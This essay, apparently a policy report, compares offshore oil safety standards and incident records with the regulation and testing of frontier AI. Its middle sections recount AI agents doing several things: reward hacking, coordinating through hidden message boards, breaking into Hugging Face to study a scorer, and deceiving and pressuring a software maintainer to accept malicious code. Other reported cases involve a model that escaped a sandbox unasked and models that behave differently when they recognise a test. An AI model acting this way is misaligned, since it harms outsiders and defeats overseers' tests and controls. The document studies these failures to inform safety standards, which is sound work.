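The offshore regulator, BSEE, now treats new technology as a reason to update its rules. Its *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026) explains that it may ask a standards body for a new standard when a technology such as deep-water drilling or floating production appears. But the rules still lag behind the standards. The same June 2026 document takes up the 2018 edition of Standard 53, more than seven years after API published it.

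### How many models fit into one revision

AI models change much faster than blowout preventers. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From September 2024 the best score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for earlier, non-reasoning models. The faster rise came with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

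Thirteen models in a row set a new record on the index between 12 September 2024 and 9 June 2026, an average of about 53 days apart. At this pace, about 35 record-setting models would appear in the five years between revisions of a standard, and about 74 in Standard 53's average gap of almost eleven years.

The release dates in Epoch AI's data, which run to August 2026, allow the same calculation for individual companies. The table counts only releases with a new version number.

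| Series | Period | New versions | Average gap | Versions in five years at this pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT, 5 to 5.6 | August 2025 to July 2026 | 7 | 56 days | 33 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus, 4 to 5 | May 2025 to July 2026 | 7 | 71 days | 26 |
| Google's Gemini Flash, 2.5 to 3.7 | April 2025 to August 2026 | 5 | 121 days | 15 |

Many of these releases were small steps. GPT-5 Pro, for example, set a record by beating GPT-5 by only 0.3 points. If a new generation means a new whole version number, OpenAI took 29 months to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and Anthropic took 14 months to get from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 5. At those rates, five years would contain between two and four generations.

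A detailed standard can become outdated in as few as two generations. A standard finished in early 2024 would predate the first reasoning models, and its five-year revision would not be due until 2029. If the index kept rising by 14 points a year, it would gain 70 points in five years. By comparison, Claude Fable 5, the record-holder in June 2026, scored 36 points higher than GPT-4 did in March 2023. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, but a standards body can't assume it will stop.

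A standard does not become obsolete just because models score higher. A rule on how to report incidents works the same for a model that scores 130 as for one that scores 160. Rising capability is more like the oil industry's move into deeper water, where crews used familiar equipment and habits at pressures the standards' drafters had not considered. An AI standard runs the same risk if it names a particular test, a training method or a safeguard that worked on weaker models.

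A standards body could also revise its texts more often than every five years. If it revised them yearly, only about seven record-setting models would appear between editions. But drafting takes time. After Macondo, API's committee worked for two years on an expedited new edition of Standard 53, even though eleven deaths gave it reason to hurry and it had decades of earlier text to start from. At the recent pace, 14 record-setting models would come out in two years.

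### What AI developers can predict

AI developers have nothing as dependable as the physics of a well, but they can estimate roughly how capable the next leading model will be, because Epoch AI's records since September 2024 lie close to a straight line. For a record-setting model released in early December 2026, the score should fall between about 165 and 175 nine times out of ten, a range equal to roughly eight months of progress.

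The more serious limitation is that an overall score does not predict what a model will do in a given situation. At Macondo, an engineer could work out in advance that seawater would lower the pressure by about 2,350 psi, and that the drill pipe and the kill line should show the same reading. The readings differed, and physics was enough to show that the crew's explanation was wrong. When an AI model behaves well in one test and badly in a similar one, its developer has no comparable theory for deciding which result to trust. The developer can run more tests, but each covers only the conditions somebody thought to try.

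An AI standard that requires a test is therefore weaker than an oil standard that requires one. Cutting a sample of pipe reveals something about all pipe of that size and steel, but the results of testing an AI model may not hold for its successor two months later, or even for the same model in a new setting. The difference is one of degree, though, because a simple cutting test would not have shown the situation that the buckled pipe created at Macondo.

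### The European standards for the AI Act

The European Union's experience gives some idea of how quickly experts can agree on formal AI standards. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets broad requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Detailed "harmonised standards" are supposed to show companies how to comply. A company that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

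In May 2023 the European Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to deliver these standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. In October 2025 the two organisations decided to let drafts skip the final formal vote if the public consultation went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called this an exceptional and temporary measure. Under it, the committee would deal with comments from the consultation in the next version of the standard, so part of the time saved came from postponing objections.

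CEN and CENELEC adopted the first of the standards, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). It took effect 41 months after the Commission's request, and in that time 17 models set a new record on Epoch AI's index. The other standards were still in development in October.

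The delay also changed the law, which shows that lawmakers who leave the details to a standards body can end up waiting for it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, cites the late standards as one reason complying had become more burdensome than expected. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. Some will now apply from December 2027 and the rest from August 2028.

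It is unclear how much of the delay comes from AI's immaturity. Smith's *What happened* lists several causes, including complex subject matter, a tight timetable, scarce resources and the need for consensus in one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. Only one cause on the list, the lack of precedent in international standards work for parts of the AI Act, is plainly about maturity. Three companies that already build similar systems could probably agree sooner, but they would be leaving out most of the people whose agreement took so long in Europe.

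These standards also concern particular uses of AI more than frontier models. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It refers companies to a code of practice, which does not bring the same presumption of compliance as a standard would. The European record shows how slow formal AI standards can be, but it offers no finished standard for frontier models that a new body could copy.

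### Procedures and security change more slowly

A standard can cover how an AI company works instead of describing its models, and much of that work changes more slowly than the company's products. Somebody has to approve each release, keep records of the tests, decide who may copy the model weights, and investigate when something goes wrong. Companies had these tasks before reasoning models and still have them now.

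The one finished European standard fits this reply. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it covers a company's quality management system, including governance, documentation and control over an AI system from development to later maintenance. It applies to all sectors. In the terms used for oil regulation, it is a management-based requirement, like API's RP 75. A large and divided committee finished this standard first, which suggests that people can agree on company procedures before they agree on the technology. This is only one case, though, and the standard is too new for anyone to know whether it will last or make AI systems safer.

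Parts of security practice are probably stable. For example, a rule that two people must approve any copying of the model weights does not depend on how the developer trained the model. But attackers improve, and better AI models can help them, so a defence that was strong enough when the committee wrote the standard may be too weak a few years later. A security standard can therefore keep the same list of controls for a long time, but the level of protection it requires has to rise.

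Procedures can also fail, as they did at Macondo, where the commission mainly criticized management. But the four versions of BP's plan suggest a kind of rule that suits a rapidly changing field. The rule would require a company to reassess the risks whenever it makes a significant change, so it would not rely on a fixed design. For an AI developer, the trigger could be a new training method, a large rise in capability, or permission for a model to act with less supervision. Such a rule could remain in use through many generations of models if the committee can define a significant change and someone outside the company checks whether the assessment took place.

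## Known and unknown ways of failing

A rule that makes a company reassess its risks after each significant change works only if the company can say what might go wrong. Not knowing how a technology might fail is a separate problem from rapid change, though people often confuse the two and argue that nobody can list the failures of a technology that changes every two months. Makers of hard disks brought out larger drives year after year, and the drives kept failing in much the same ways, through worn bearings, scratched surfaces and faulty electronics. The Comet, the first jet airliner in passenger service, changed little between 1952, when it entered service, and 1954, when two of them broke up in the air because the metal of the cabin had cracked far sooner than its designers expected.

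The two problems also need different remedies. A standards committee can respond to a fast-changing technology by meeting more often or by writing standards for procedures instead of products. Meeting more often doesn't help if nobody knows how the technology fails, because the committee has nothing to put in the standard.

### A hazard and operability study, step by step

Oil and chemical engineers look for failures on paper before they build anything. Their best-known method is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which the British chemical company ICI developed in the 1960s. A small team of designers, operators and maintenance staff goes through a plant's drawings, often for weeks. On an offshore platform, for example, the team would study the separator, a closed steel vessel in which gas rises out of the oil and water sinks to the bottom.

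1. The team chooses one section of the plant, in this case the separator and the pipes connected to it.
2. It writes down the design intent: how much fluid should enter, at what pressure the vessel should hold it, and where the gas, oil and water should leave.
3. It combines a guide word, such as "no", "more", "less" or "reverse", with a physical quantity, such as flow, pressure or level. "More pressure" is one possible deviation from the intent.
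4. It lists the causes. The pressure could rise because the valve on the gas outlet sticks shut, or because a compressor further along stops.
5. It works out the consequences if nothing intervenes. The vessel could burst and release gas near hot machinery.
6. It lists the existing safeguards, such as an alarm, a switch that cuts off the inflow and a relief valve.
7. If these seem too weak, it records what has to change and who is responsible, and then takes the next deviation.

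The guide words make people consider deviations they would otherwise skip, such as the harmless-sounding "less level." If the oil in a separator runs too low, high-pressure gas can escape through the oil outlet into equipment built for low pressure.

Separators resemble one another, so the industry can apply what it learns from one to others. API's Recommended Practice 14C, on safety systems for offshore production, lists the undesirable events for each common type of component and the devices that protect against them. For a pressure vessel, these events include overpressure, leaks and liquid overflow. An AI standards body would need a similar list of known failure modes to write anything as specific.

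### A barrier diagram for a blowout

A HAZOP covers many small deviations. For one large accident, such as a blowout, engineers often draw a barrier diagram, also called a bow-tie because of its shape. They put the blowout in the middle. On the left they write the threats that could cause it, such as mud that is too light or cement that does not seal. On the right they write the possible consequences, such as a fire or a spill. Then they draw a line from each threat to the blowout and from the blowout to each consequence, and mark the barriers along each line.

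| Barrier | Side of the diagram | What it does | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drilling mud | Before the blowout | Holds back oil and gas by its weight | The mud is too light or drains into cracks in the rock |
| Casing and cement | Before | Seal the well off from the rock | The cement is porous or leaves a gap |
| Checks on flow and pressure | Before | Let the crew notice an inflow and close the well | The crew is busy or misreads a gauge |
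| Blowout preventer | Before | Closes around the pipe or cuts it | Flat batteries or a buckled pipe |
| Gas detectors and engine shutdown | After | Remove anything that could light the gas | The gas spreads faster than the shutdown |
| Lifeboats | After | Get the crew off the rig | Fire blocks the way to them |

Finally, the engineers ask who prevents each entry in the last column. If flat batteries can disable the blowout preventer, somebody has to test them regularly, and a standard can specify how often.

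### Where a frontier model breaks the assumptions

In a HAZOP, a deviation is a departure from a stated design intent. An AI developer can describe how it wants a model to behave, but it cannot build the model from that description as a workshop builds a valve from a drawing. The model learns whatever behaviour scored well in training. In one training task that OpenAI reviewed in 2026, an agent (a model that works through a task on its own with software tools) had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It reached the original through a flaw in the set-up, copied it and received a reward, so the training strengthened the behaviour. OpenAI adds that developers often want a capable agent to find shortcuts, which makes it difficult to separate acceptable shortcuts from unacceptable ones during training. A HAZOP team would need that distinction to identify deviations.

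The methods also rely on components with separate functions. A relief valve has one job, and an engineer can test it alone. An AI model uses the same weights to write code, plan tasks and answer moral questions, and nobody can isolate the part that does one of these and test it. The filters, monitors and human reviewers around the model also affect one another. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, argues that analysts therefore cannot understand such a system by studying its pieces one at a time.

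A separator has a rated pressure and a known range of fluids, and its operator can refuse to exceed them. A general-purpose model has no such limits, since customers bring it tasks the developer never considered. Even the developer's own uses can go beyond what it tested. Anthropic gave an earlier model, Mythos Preview, a 24-hour review before wider use inside the company. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal work, because a short review could not easily reproduce long tasks on connected systems.

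Some users also want the model to cause harm, and they can keep trying requests, looking for one that the safeguards miss. A HAZOP team mostly looks for accidents, such as a valve that sticks. Oil companies have to guard against sabotage too, but they can largely handle it separately, with measures such as fences and passwords. AI developers can't separate the two as easily, because someone attacking a chatbot uses the same interface as every other customer.

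Finally, oil equipment does not react to being tested. Crews may take more care while an inspector is on board, but a steel ram cuts pipe the same way regardless. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises to see whether they would attack uninvolved third parties. The Anthropic models released after Claude Mythos 5 attacked them far less often than Mythos 5 did. But the newer models also wrote much more often in their reasoning that the exercise might be a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 did so in only 2 per cent of runs. The researchers could not tell whether the newer models were safer or only better at spotting tests.

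A model that recognises a simulation can also distort test results in the opposite direction, because it may do things to an imaginary target that it would not do to a real one. In 89 per cent of its runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that the results it was getting back were fabricated. Its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, but they are uncertain evidence of what it would do on a real network.

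### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and it ran tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Roughly 700 later took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models and data.

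Many of the agents had a task that could not be done. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to steal from Hugging Face, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn there how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make a false success look genuine. In their reasoning, the agents assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained an answer, but OpenAI had not built such a check.

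METR's account of the motive is more detailed and comes from outsiders. But METR's three investigators spent just six days at OpenAI and covered events only up to 13 July. They had so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

The basic type of failure was well known as reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to earn a high score without doing the task as intended. OpenAI had published work on it a decade earlier and says that it occurs in all current frontier language models. Mylius's 2025 list of hazards even includes an agent that opens unauthorised communication channels, although its example is a connection to an outside service rather than to other agents. The scale of the incident was new. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking a target without authorisation.

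OpenAI also had warnings. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on an internal system, and one of OpenAI's teams had seen some of this activity by the end of the month. On 27 June, a security alarm led staff to an agent message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July, the activity took the internal system down. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, although the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand what the messages meant. New agents set up another board the next day.

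### Mythos 5's attack on a software maintainer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found the second incident on 28 July. It had been running a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network and had left the agents connected to the internet so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 122 runs with seven models. In ten of them, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. One of the ten involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other nine were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports.

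In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created false identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. The task was very hard, as it was at OpenAI, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made it seem impossible to complete within the rules. Agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had what they needed to complete the task without doing so.

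AISI says it did not anticipate the extent or severity of this behaviour. Researchers had long discussed the possibility that a model would deceive people as a by-product of pursuing a goal, but AISI describes this as largely theoretical until recently. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement soon enough. It also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it was unclear whether models trained to behave well needed that instruction.

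OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action in AISI's exercise, but that left very little time to redesign the test. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained access to another organisation's system during an evaluation, which would have given more warning if anyone had known about it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found this case only in August, after its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts drawn from a wider range and found no further case as serious.

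AISI's follow-up work suggests why ordinary testing might not have revealed the danger. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the attack in a simulation, adding increasing evidence to the model's notes that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When they asked Mythos 5 directly, it increasingly answered that an attack would harm someone real. When they let it continue the task, it attacked in every run they observed. It still attacked in 3 of 25 runs when a section in its notes told it not to. If a hazard analysis had listed "the model knows this is harmful" as a safeguard, the model's answers to questions would have supported it, but the safeguard would have failed in use.

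### Recurring AI failures and organisational failures in oil

Despite their differences, both incidents involved a persistent agent, a task it could not complete or found very hard, and a forbidden way to succeed. The same pattern appeared in other companies' models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. If the same few kinds of failure keep recurring, a standards body can name them and require companies to test for them.

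AI evaluators have begun to build a list of known failures. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested whether the model would attack outsiders during a simulated exercise. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026), published two months after the discovery of the Mythos 5 attack, found that it did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Oil companies built their lists in a similar way, adding a failure after it had surprised somebody.

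But a family of failures is much less specific than a failure mode. "Overpressure" is a useful category for the designer of a separator because only a few pipes lead into the vessel, so a team can trace every way the pressure could rise and fit a device for each. "Gaming the grading" can take a different form in every task. OpenAI says that it has fixed the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but that some still get through as tasks grow more complex and models more capable. In June 2026 an expert could have predicted confidently that agents would cheat on a hard test, but it would have been much harder to predict that hundreds of them would organise themselves to study the scorer.

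Oil engineers can list the failures of their hardware fairly completely, but their lists have gaps too, mostly where people and organisations are involved. The mistakes at Macondo concerned well-known hazards, and the investigators blamed management for most of them. A barrier diagram can include a box for "crew notices the inflow", but it represents the crew much as it would a valve. A HAZOP of the equipment won't necessarily cover what happens when a supervisor offers a reassuring explanation for a bad reading.

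This narrows the contrast with AI, because much of what went wrong in July 2026 was organisational and would be familiar to an oil-accident investigator. OpenAI's staff saw an alarm and let the test continue, and AISI relied on a judgement it had made for weaker models. A standard could require someone with authority to review such an alarm, or set a date for reconsidering an old judgement, even if no one had yet explained why the models behaved as they did.

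### Hazard analysis applied to AI

Frontier developers' published safety frameworks mention expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting as ways to identify risks. Mylius found no description in them of a structured method like those used in hazardous industries. Mylius's paper tries one such method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers already use in aviation, cars and rail. STPA treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits, and does not assume that any part has broken.

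An STPA team first decides which losses it wants to prevent and which conditions could lead to them. It then draws a diagram of everyone and everything that gives instructions in the system, including managers, software and AI agents, and the information each receives in return. For each instruction, the team asks whether harm could follow if it is missing, if it is given when it should not be, if it comes too early, too late or out of order, or if it lasts too long or stops too soon. Where harm could follow, the team works out how that situation could come about.

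Mylius applied this to an AI agent doing research inside an AI company. One unsafe instruction he identified was a late shutdown, where the responsible team sees signs of a serious problem but delays stopping the agent. A possible cause was commercial pressure to finish the research, combined with security staff who lacked the authority to insist on a shutdown. This can happen without any component failing. It resembles the decision at OpenAI in June 2026 not to stop the test, although OpenAI does not attribute that decision to commercial pressure in its report.

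The method therefore found at least one kind of failure that later occurred, which is encouraging. But the paper works through only one scenario, and finding extra causes was not a demanding test because the earlier safety case sketch used for comparison was never meant to be complete. Nobody has yet shown that STPA prevented an AI incident. The paper's best evidence of STPA's value comes from ordinary software, where two Google engineers found defects while working part-time for five months. Finding those defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

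STPA avoids two assumptions that cause trouble for a HAZOP. It does not need components with separate functions, and it needs only limits, such as "the agent must not send sensitive data outside the company", rather than a full design intent. But it depends heavily on the diagram. An analyst drawing OpenAI's test system would have shown each agent connected to the internal service that supplied its software. To foresee the message board, the analyst would have had to notice that this service could also carry messages between agents that the company believed were isolated.

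Probabilistic risk assessment adds numbers to such an analysis. Engineers estimate how often each threat arises and how often each barrier fails, then combine the figures. If three barriers each fail one time in ten, independently, all three fail together one time in a thousand. If whatever gets past the first barrier also helps defeat the other two, all three could fail together close to one time in ten. Agents that share their discoveries make this kind of linked failure more likely. OpenAI concluded that a company needs several overlapping controls that do not depend on one another.

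Some protections work without a complete list of possible failures. AISI (2026) concluded after its own incident that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. A standard could require that today, much as a blast wall on an oil platform protects the crew from an explosion regardless of its cause. But the wall works because an explosion does not search for a way around it, whereas AI agents can. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in their test environment.

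## Decades of incident records against a few years of them

A standards committee with a list of known failures knows what to guard against, but it needs an incident record to know how often each failure happens. Without that record, it can't judge which failures justify an expensive safeguard, or whether the safeguard it required five years ago has worked. Oil companies have kept incident records for decades. California's law on frontier AI, which KQED describes as the first of its kind in the United States, has required incident reports only since January 2026.

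### What a record has to contain

A committee that wants to know whether a new rule on cementing has made blowouts rarer first needs to define a blowout. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute with a database of offshore blowouts, counts an event as a blowout only if fluid from the rock flows out of the well, or between layers of rock, after all the planned barriers have failed. If the crew stops the flow with the barriers it had when the trouble started, SINTEF classes the event as a well release. Without this distinction, an event in which the crew closed the well within minutes would count the same as the Deepwater Horizon blowout.

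The committee also needs a count of the events and of exposure, the amount of activity in which an event could have happened. Ten blowouts would be a terrible record for 1,000 wells but a fairly good one for 100,000. Conditions also have to stay similar enough for past rates to predict future ones. A rate from shallow-water wells of the 1980s may be badly wrong for deep-water wells today.

### Deaths, leaks and blowouts in the oil records

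IOGP has collected its members' safety data since 1985, and its *Safety performance indicators* (2026) describes the resulting safety database as the largest in oil and gas exploration and production. For 2024, members reported 32 deaths in 4,159 million hours of work. That is 0.77 deaths per 100 million hours, more than 90 per cent below the 1985 rate, according to the Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Report presents complex safety picture as fatalities rise but fatality rate dips* (2025).

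Deaths rose by 63 per cent in 2025, to 52. Frost (2026), in *Monthly Reflections June 2026*, a letter from IOGP's safety director, adds that hours worked fell by 7 per cent, so the death rate rose even more, by 75 per cent, to about 1.3.

Deaths are a poor measure of process safety, because many large leaks hurt nobody. API's *Recommended Practice 754* (2021), written for refineries and petrochemical plants, therefore sorts safety indicators into four tiers. API considers the top two suitable for public reporting and intends the other two for use inside each plant. The thresholds below come from API's *Guide to Reporting Process Safety Events* (2022).

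| Tier | What the company counts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with the most serious consequences | A death; fire damage of $100,000 or more; 500 kg of flammable gas escaping outdoors within an hour |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | An injury that needs more than first aid; fire damage of $2,500 or more; 50 kg of flammable gas |
| 3 | Challenges to the safety systems | Pressure passes its limit and a relief valve opens |
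| 4 | The condition of barriers and management | Inspections or training that the plant has not done on time |

Tier 1 events are rare at any one plant. Tier 3 and 4 events are much more common, and a plant can use them to find a weakness before it causes a large release.

To compare plants of different sizes, a company divides its number of Tier 1 events by the hours worked and multiplies by 200,000. Keim, testifying for API before the US Chemical Safety Board, explained that figure as the hours 100 workers work in a year. A refinery with two Tier 1 events in a million hours has a rate of 0.4. Hours worked is an imperfect measure of exposure, since a leak depends more on pipes and pressures than on the number of people on site. API chose it as a compromise between relevance to harm, ready availability and use across different kinds of plant. It considered other measures, including the volume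 of oil processed, but decided that none struck this balance.

The natural measure of exposure for blowouts is the number of wells. Holand (2017) used SINTEF's data to examine 156 losses of well control worldwide from 2000 to 2015, 82 of them in the US Gulf of Mexico. The study, *Loss of Well Control Occurrence and Size Estimators, Phase I and II*, was done for the US offshore regulator and sorts the incidents by operation and cause. Few happened while crews were preparing a finished well for production, but in 87 per cent of those the crew noticed the inflow late. A committee can use such a finding to decide where to require better detection.

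Analysts turn these counts into frequencies for planning. IOGP's *Risk assessment data directory blowout frequencies* (2019) lists such figures for use on wells anywhere in the world. For one planned Norwegian exploration well of an ordinary type, analysts used a frequency of roughly one blowout in 8,500 wells. A company planning 20 such wells would face about a 1 in 400 chance of at least one blowout and could compare that risk with the cost of an extra barrier.

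### Where the oil records fall short

Companies submit their data to IOGP voluntarily, and IOGP warns that its process safety figures do not necessarily represent the whole industry. SINTEF's blowout database held 711 events by the end of 2022, with up to 51 pieces of information about each, but only its sponsors can use it. SINTEF rates its information on human error as generally poor, because the people involved frequently mask their errors. The database also keeps blowouts and exposure data separate, so users can't read a blowout frequency directly from it.

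The National Commission's staff found similar gaps when they investigated the Macondo blowout. Their paper *Continuous Improvement Is Essential* says that regulators and industry groups collected offshore data so differently that nobody could properly compare the effects of different national rules. The international regulators' forum had comparable figures for only four years, 2006 to 2009.

Some of the missing data concerned deep water, where the industry's practice had fallen behind. BOEM, the federal office that leases the US seabed, had enough data on losses of well control to calculate rates with confidence intervals for different operations (BOEM 2014). But it didn't know how many wells there were in each range of water depth, so it could not calculate how the rate changed as companies moved into deeper water.

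Definitions also change. According to Chemical Processing, API raised the Tier 1 threshold for fire damage from $25,000 to $100,000. A $50,000 fire that harmed nobody would have been Tier 1 under the old rule and is Tier 2 under the new one, so the Tier 1 count can fall without any plant becoming safer. Better reporting can also make a count rise. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) describes a British campaign from 2000 to 2004 against oil and gas leaks, during which major releases fell by 33 per cent and reports of minor ones rose by 50 per cent. The British regulator attributed the increase to companies' greater awareness that they had to report small leaks.

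A low injury rate does not mean that a disaster is unlikely, because preventing falls and vehicle accidents does not stop the cement in a well from failing. IOGP's safety director writes in *Monthly Reflections July 2026* (Frost, 2026) that major accident hazards have "no direct correlation to personal safety performance". In 2025 the recordable injury rate among IOGP's members fell by 6 per cent while their death rate rose.

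Near misses are a better warning, but the US regulator collected few reports of them before Macondo. The Chemical Safety Board found that the regulator received no more than eight reports of lost well control a year from the Gulf of Mexico, too few to reveal a trend. Kicks, which are unwanted inflows into a well that can lead to a blowout if the crew does not control them, are more common. Transocean, the owner of the Deepwater Horizon, recorded 7 kicks in North America in 2006 and 19 in 2009, but the regulator did not require these figures. In 2003 the regulator also considered requiring companies to report hours worked, the usual measure of exposure, but it did not do so until 2011.

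Incident records help only if people act on them. The National Academies' *Recommendations from Key Reports* (2023) includes a finding that neither the companies at Macondo nor the regulator had used data on incidents and near misses to adjust their standards and practices. Not long before the blowout, Transocean had a similar near miss on another well but did not tell the Deepwater Horizon's crew what it had learned.

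Norway's petroleum regulator, Havtil, counts near misses that could have become major accidents. It recorded three at the country's seven onshore plants in 2025, down from six in 2024. With numbers this small, chance alone could easily produce such a fall.

Catastrophes are rarer still, and a single one can dominate decades of data. In the US Gulf and other areas with comparable regulation, Holand counted 186 losses of well control from 1980 to 1999, with 58 deaths. One accident off Brazil in 1984, when a cable snapped as the crew lowered a lifeboat, caused 37 of the deaths. From 2000 to 2015 there were 117 events and 13 deaths, 11 of them on the Deepwater Horizon. Most losses of well control do not lead to a fire. Peloton's *SINTEF blowout database* lists 307 events in American, British and Norwegian waters from 1980 to 2022, excluding those caused by storms and other outside forces, and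 31 of the 307 ignited.

The oil industry therefore has good statistics on leaks, kicks and smaller losses of control, but weak ones on the disasters people fear most. A body for frontier AI would lack good statistics on both, so it would differ clearly from API only in lacking them for the smaller incidents.

### AI incident databases and reporting laws

The public AI Incident Database has been online since 2020, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development runs a similar AI Incidents Monitor. Both depend heavily on news stories. They are useful for learning what kinds of harm occur, from faked videos to dangerous chatbot advice, but they don't measure how much people use AI. If the number of entries doubles in a year, AI may have become more dangerous, people may be using it more, or journalists may be paying more attention.

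Reports that companies must file by law could be more complete. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers laws in California, New York and Illinois that require incident reporting for frontier AI. The European Union has a similar requirement for the most capable general-purpose models.

| Jurisdiction | Time allowed for a report | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
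| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| European Union | "Without undue delay" under the AI Act; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code of practice, depending on the harm | In force since August 2025 |

California's 24-hour rule is for reports to law enforcement, according to the state Assembly's analysis of the bill. Short deadlines help the authorities respond to an emergency, but they do little for a statistical record. An engineer who wants to know how often something happens can wait two weeks for a good description, and a report written within 72 hours may have to leave out the cause.

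California's law, in the text published by Counsel Stack, requires an incident report to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. It does not require the number of times people used the model in a similar way without trouble, so thirty reports in a year could come from thirty million uses or thirty billion.

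Outsiders will also see little of the reports. According to CalMatters (2025), the public cannot obtain them through records requests, and even the versions sent to the legislature and the governor may be partly redacted. The state's own summary is supposed to fill part of this gap, but the first one is not due until 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*), so there is no official count yet of the incidents companies reported in 2026.

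That count will leave out some of the year's most serious events. California requires reports of only a limited set of incidents that happen outside evaluations, as Mission Local reported in September 2026, so the requirement did not apply when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The state agency that receives the reports told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

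The oil industry has a partial precedent for this exemption. API's guide excludes leaks in research laboratories, where quantities are usually small, but includes pilot plants, which are built to make something close to a saleable product. Tens of thousands of agents working on a network with a path to the internet resemble a pilot plant more than a research laboratory. A standards body that copied API's distinction would count incidents in large evaluations.

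An AI standard could also borrow API's central event, the loss of containment. For AI, this might mean that a model reached a system outside the environment its developer had approved. The definition would need some care. KQED describes a test in April in which a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so and then, without being asked, built a way to reach the wider internet. A sensible rule might count only the unrequested step.

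Companies can share some information without a law requiring it. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have signed an agreement to exchange information on threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found that the details of how members use the agreement are unclear. If the exchange works, it may resemble SINTEF's database, which has helped its sponsors for decades but lets outsiders see only selected statistics.

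### Zero failures in 1,000 trials

Without much of a record from real use, AI developers rely on tests. A clean test result is weaker evidence than it looks.

Suppose a developer gives a model 1,000 requests of a dangerous kind and it handles every one safely. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)^1,000. Statisticians commonly rule out any failure rate that would make the result less than 5 per cent likely. Solving (1 − *p*)^1,000 = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.003, so the test shows only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the model fails no more than about 3 times in 1,000. For any large number of trials *n* without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

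If customers make a million such requests a day, the result is compatible with as many as 3,000 failures a day. The real number may be much lower, or even zero, but 1,000 trials are too few to show that.

| Trials, all without failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day this allows at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |

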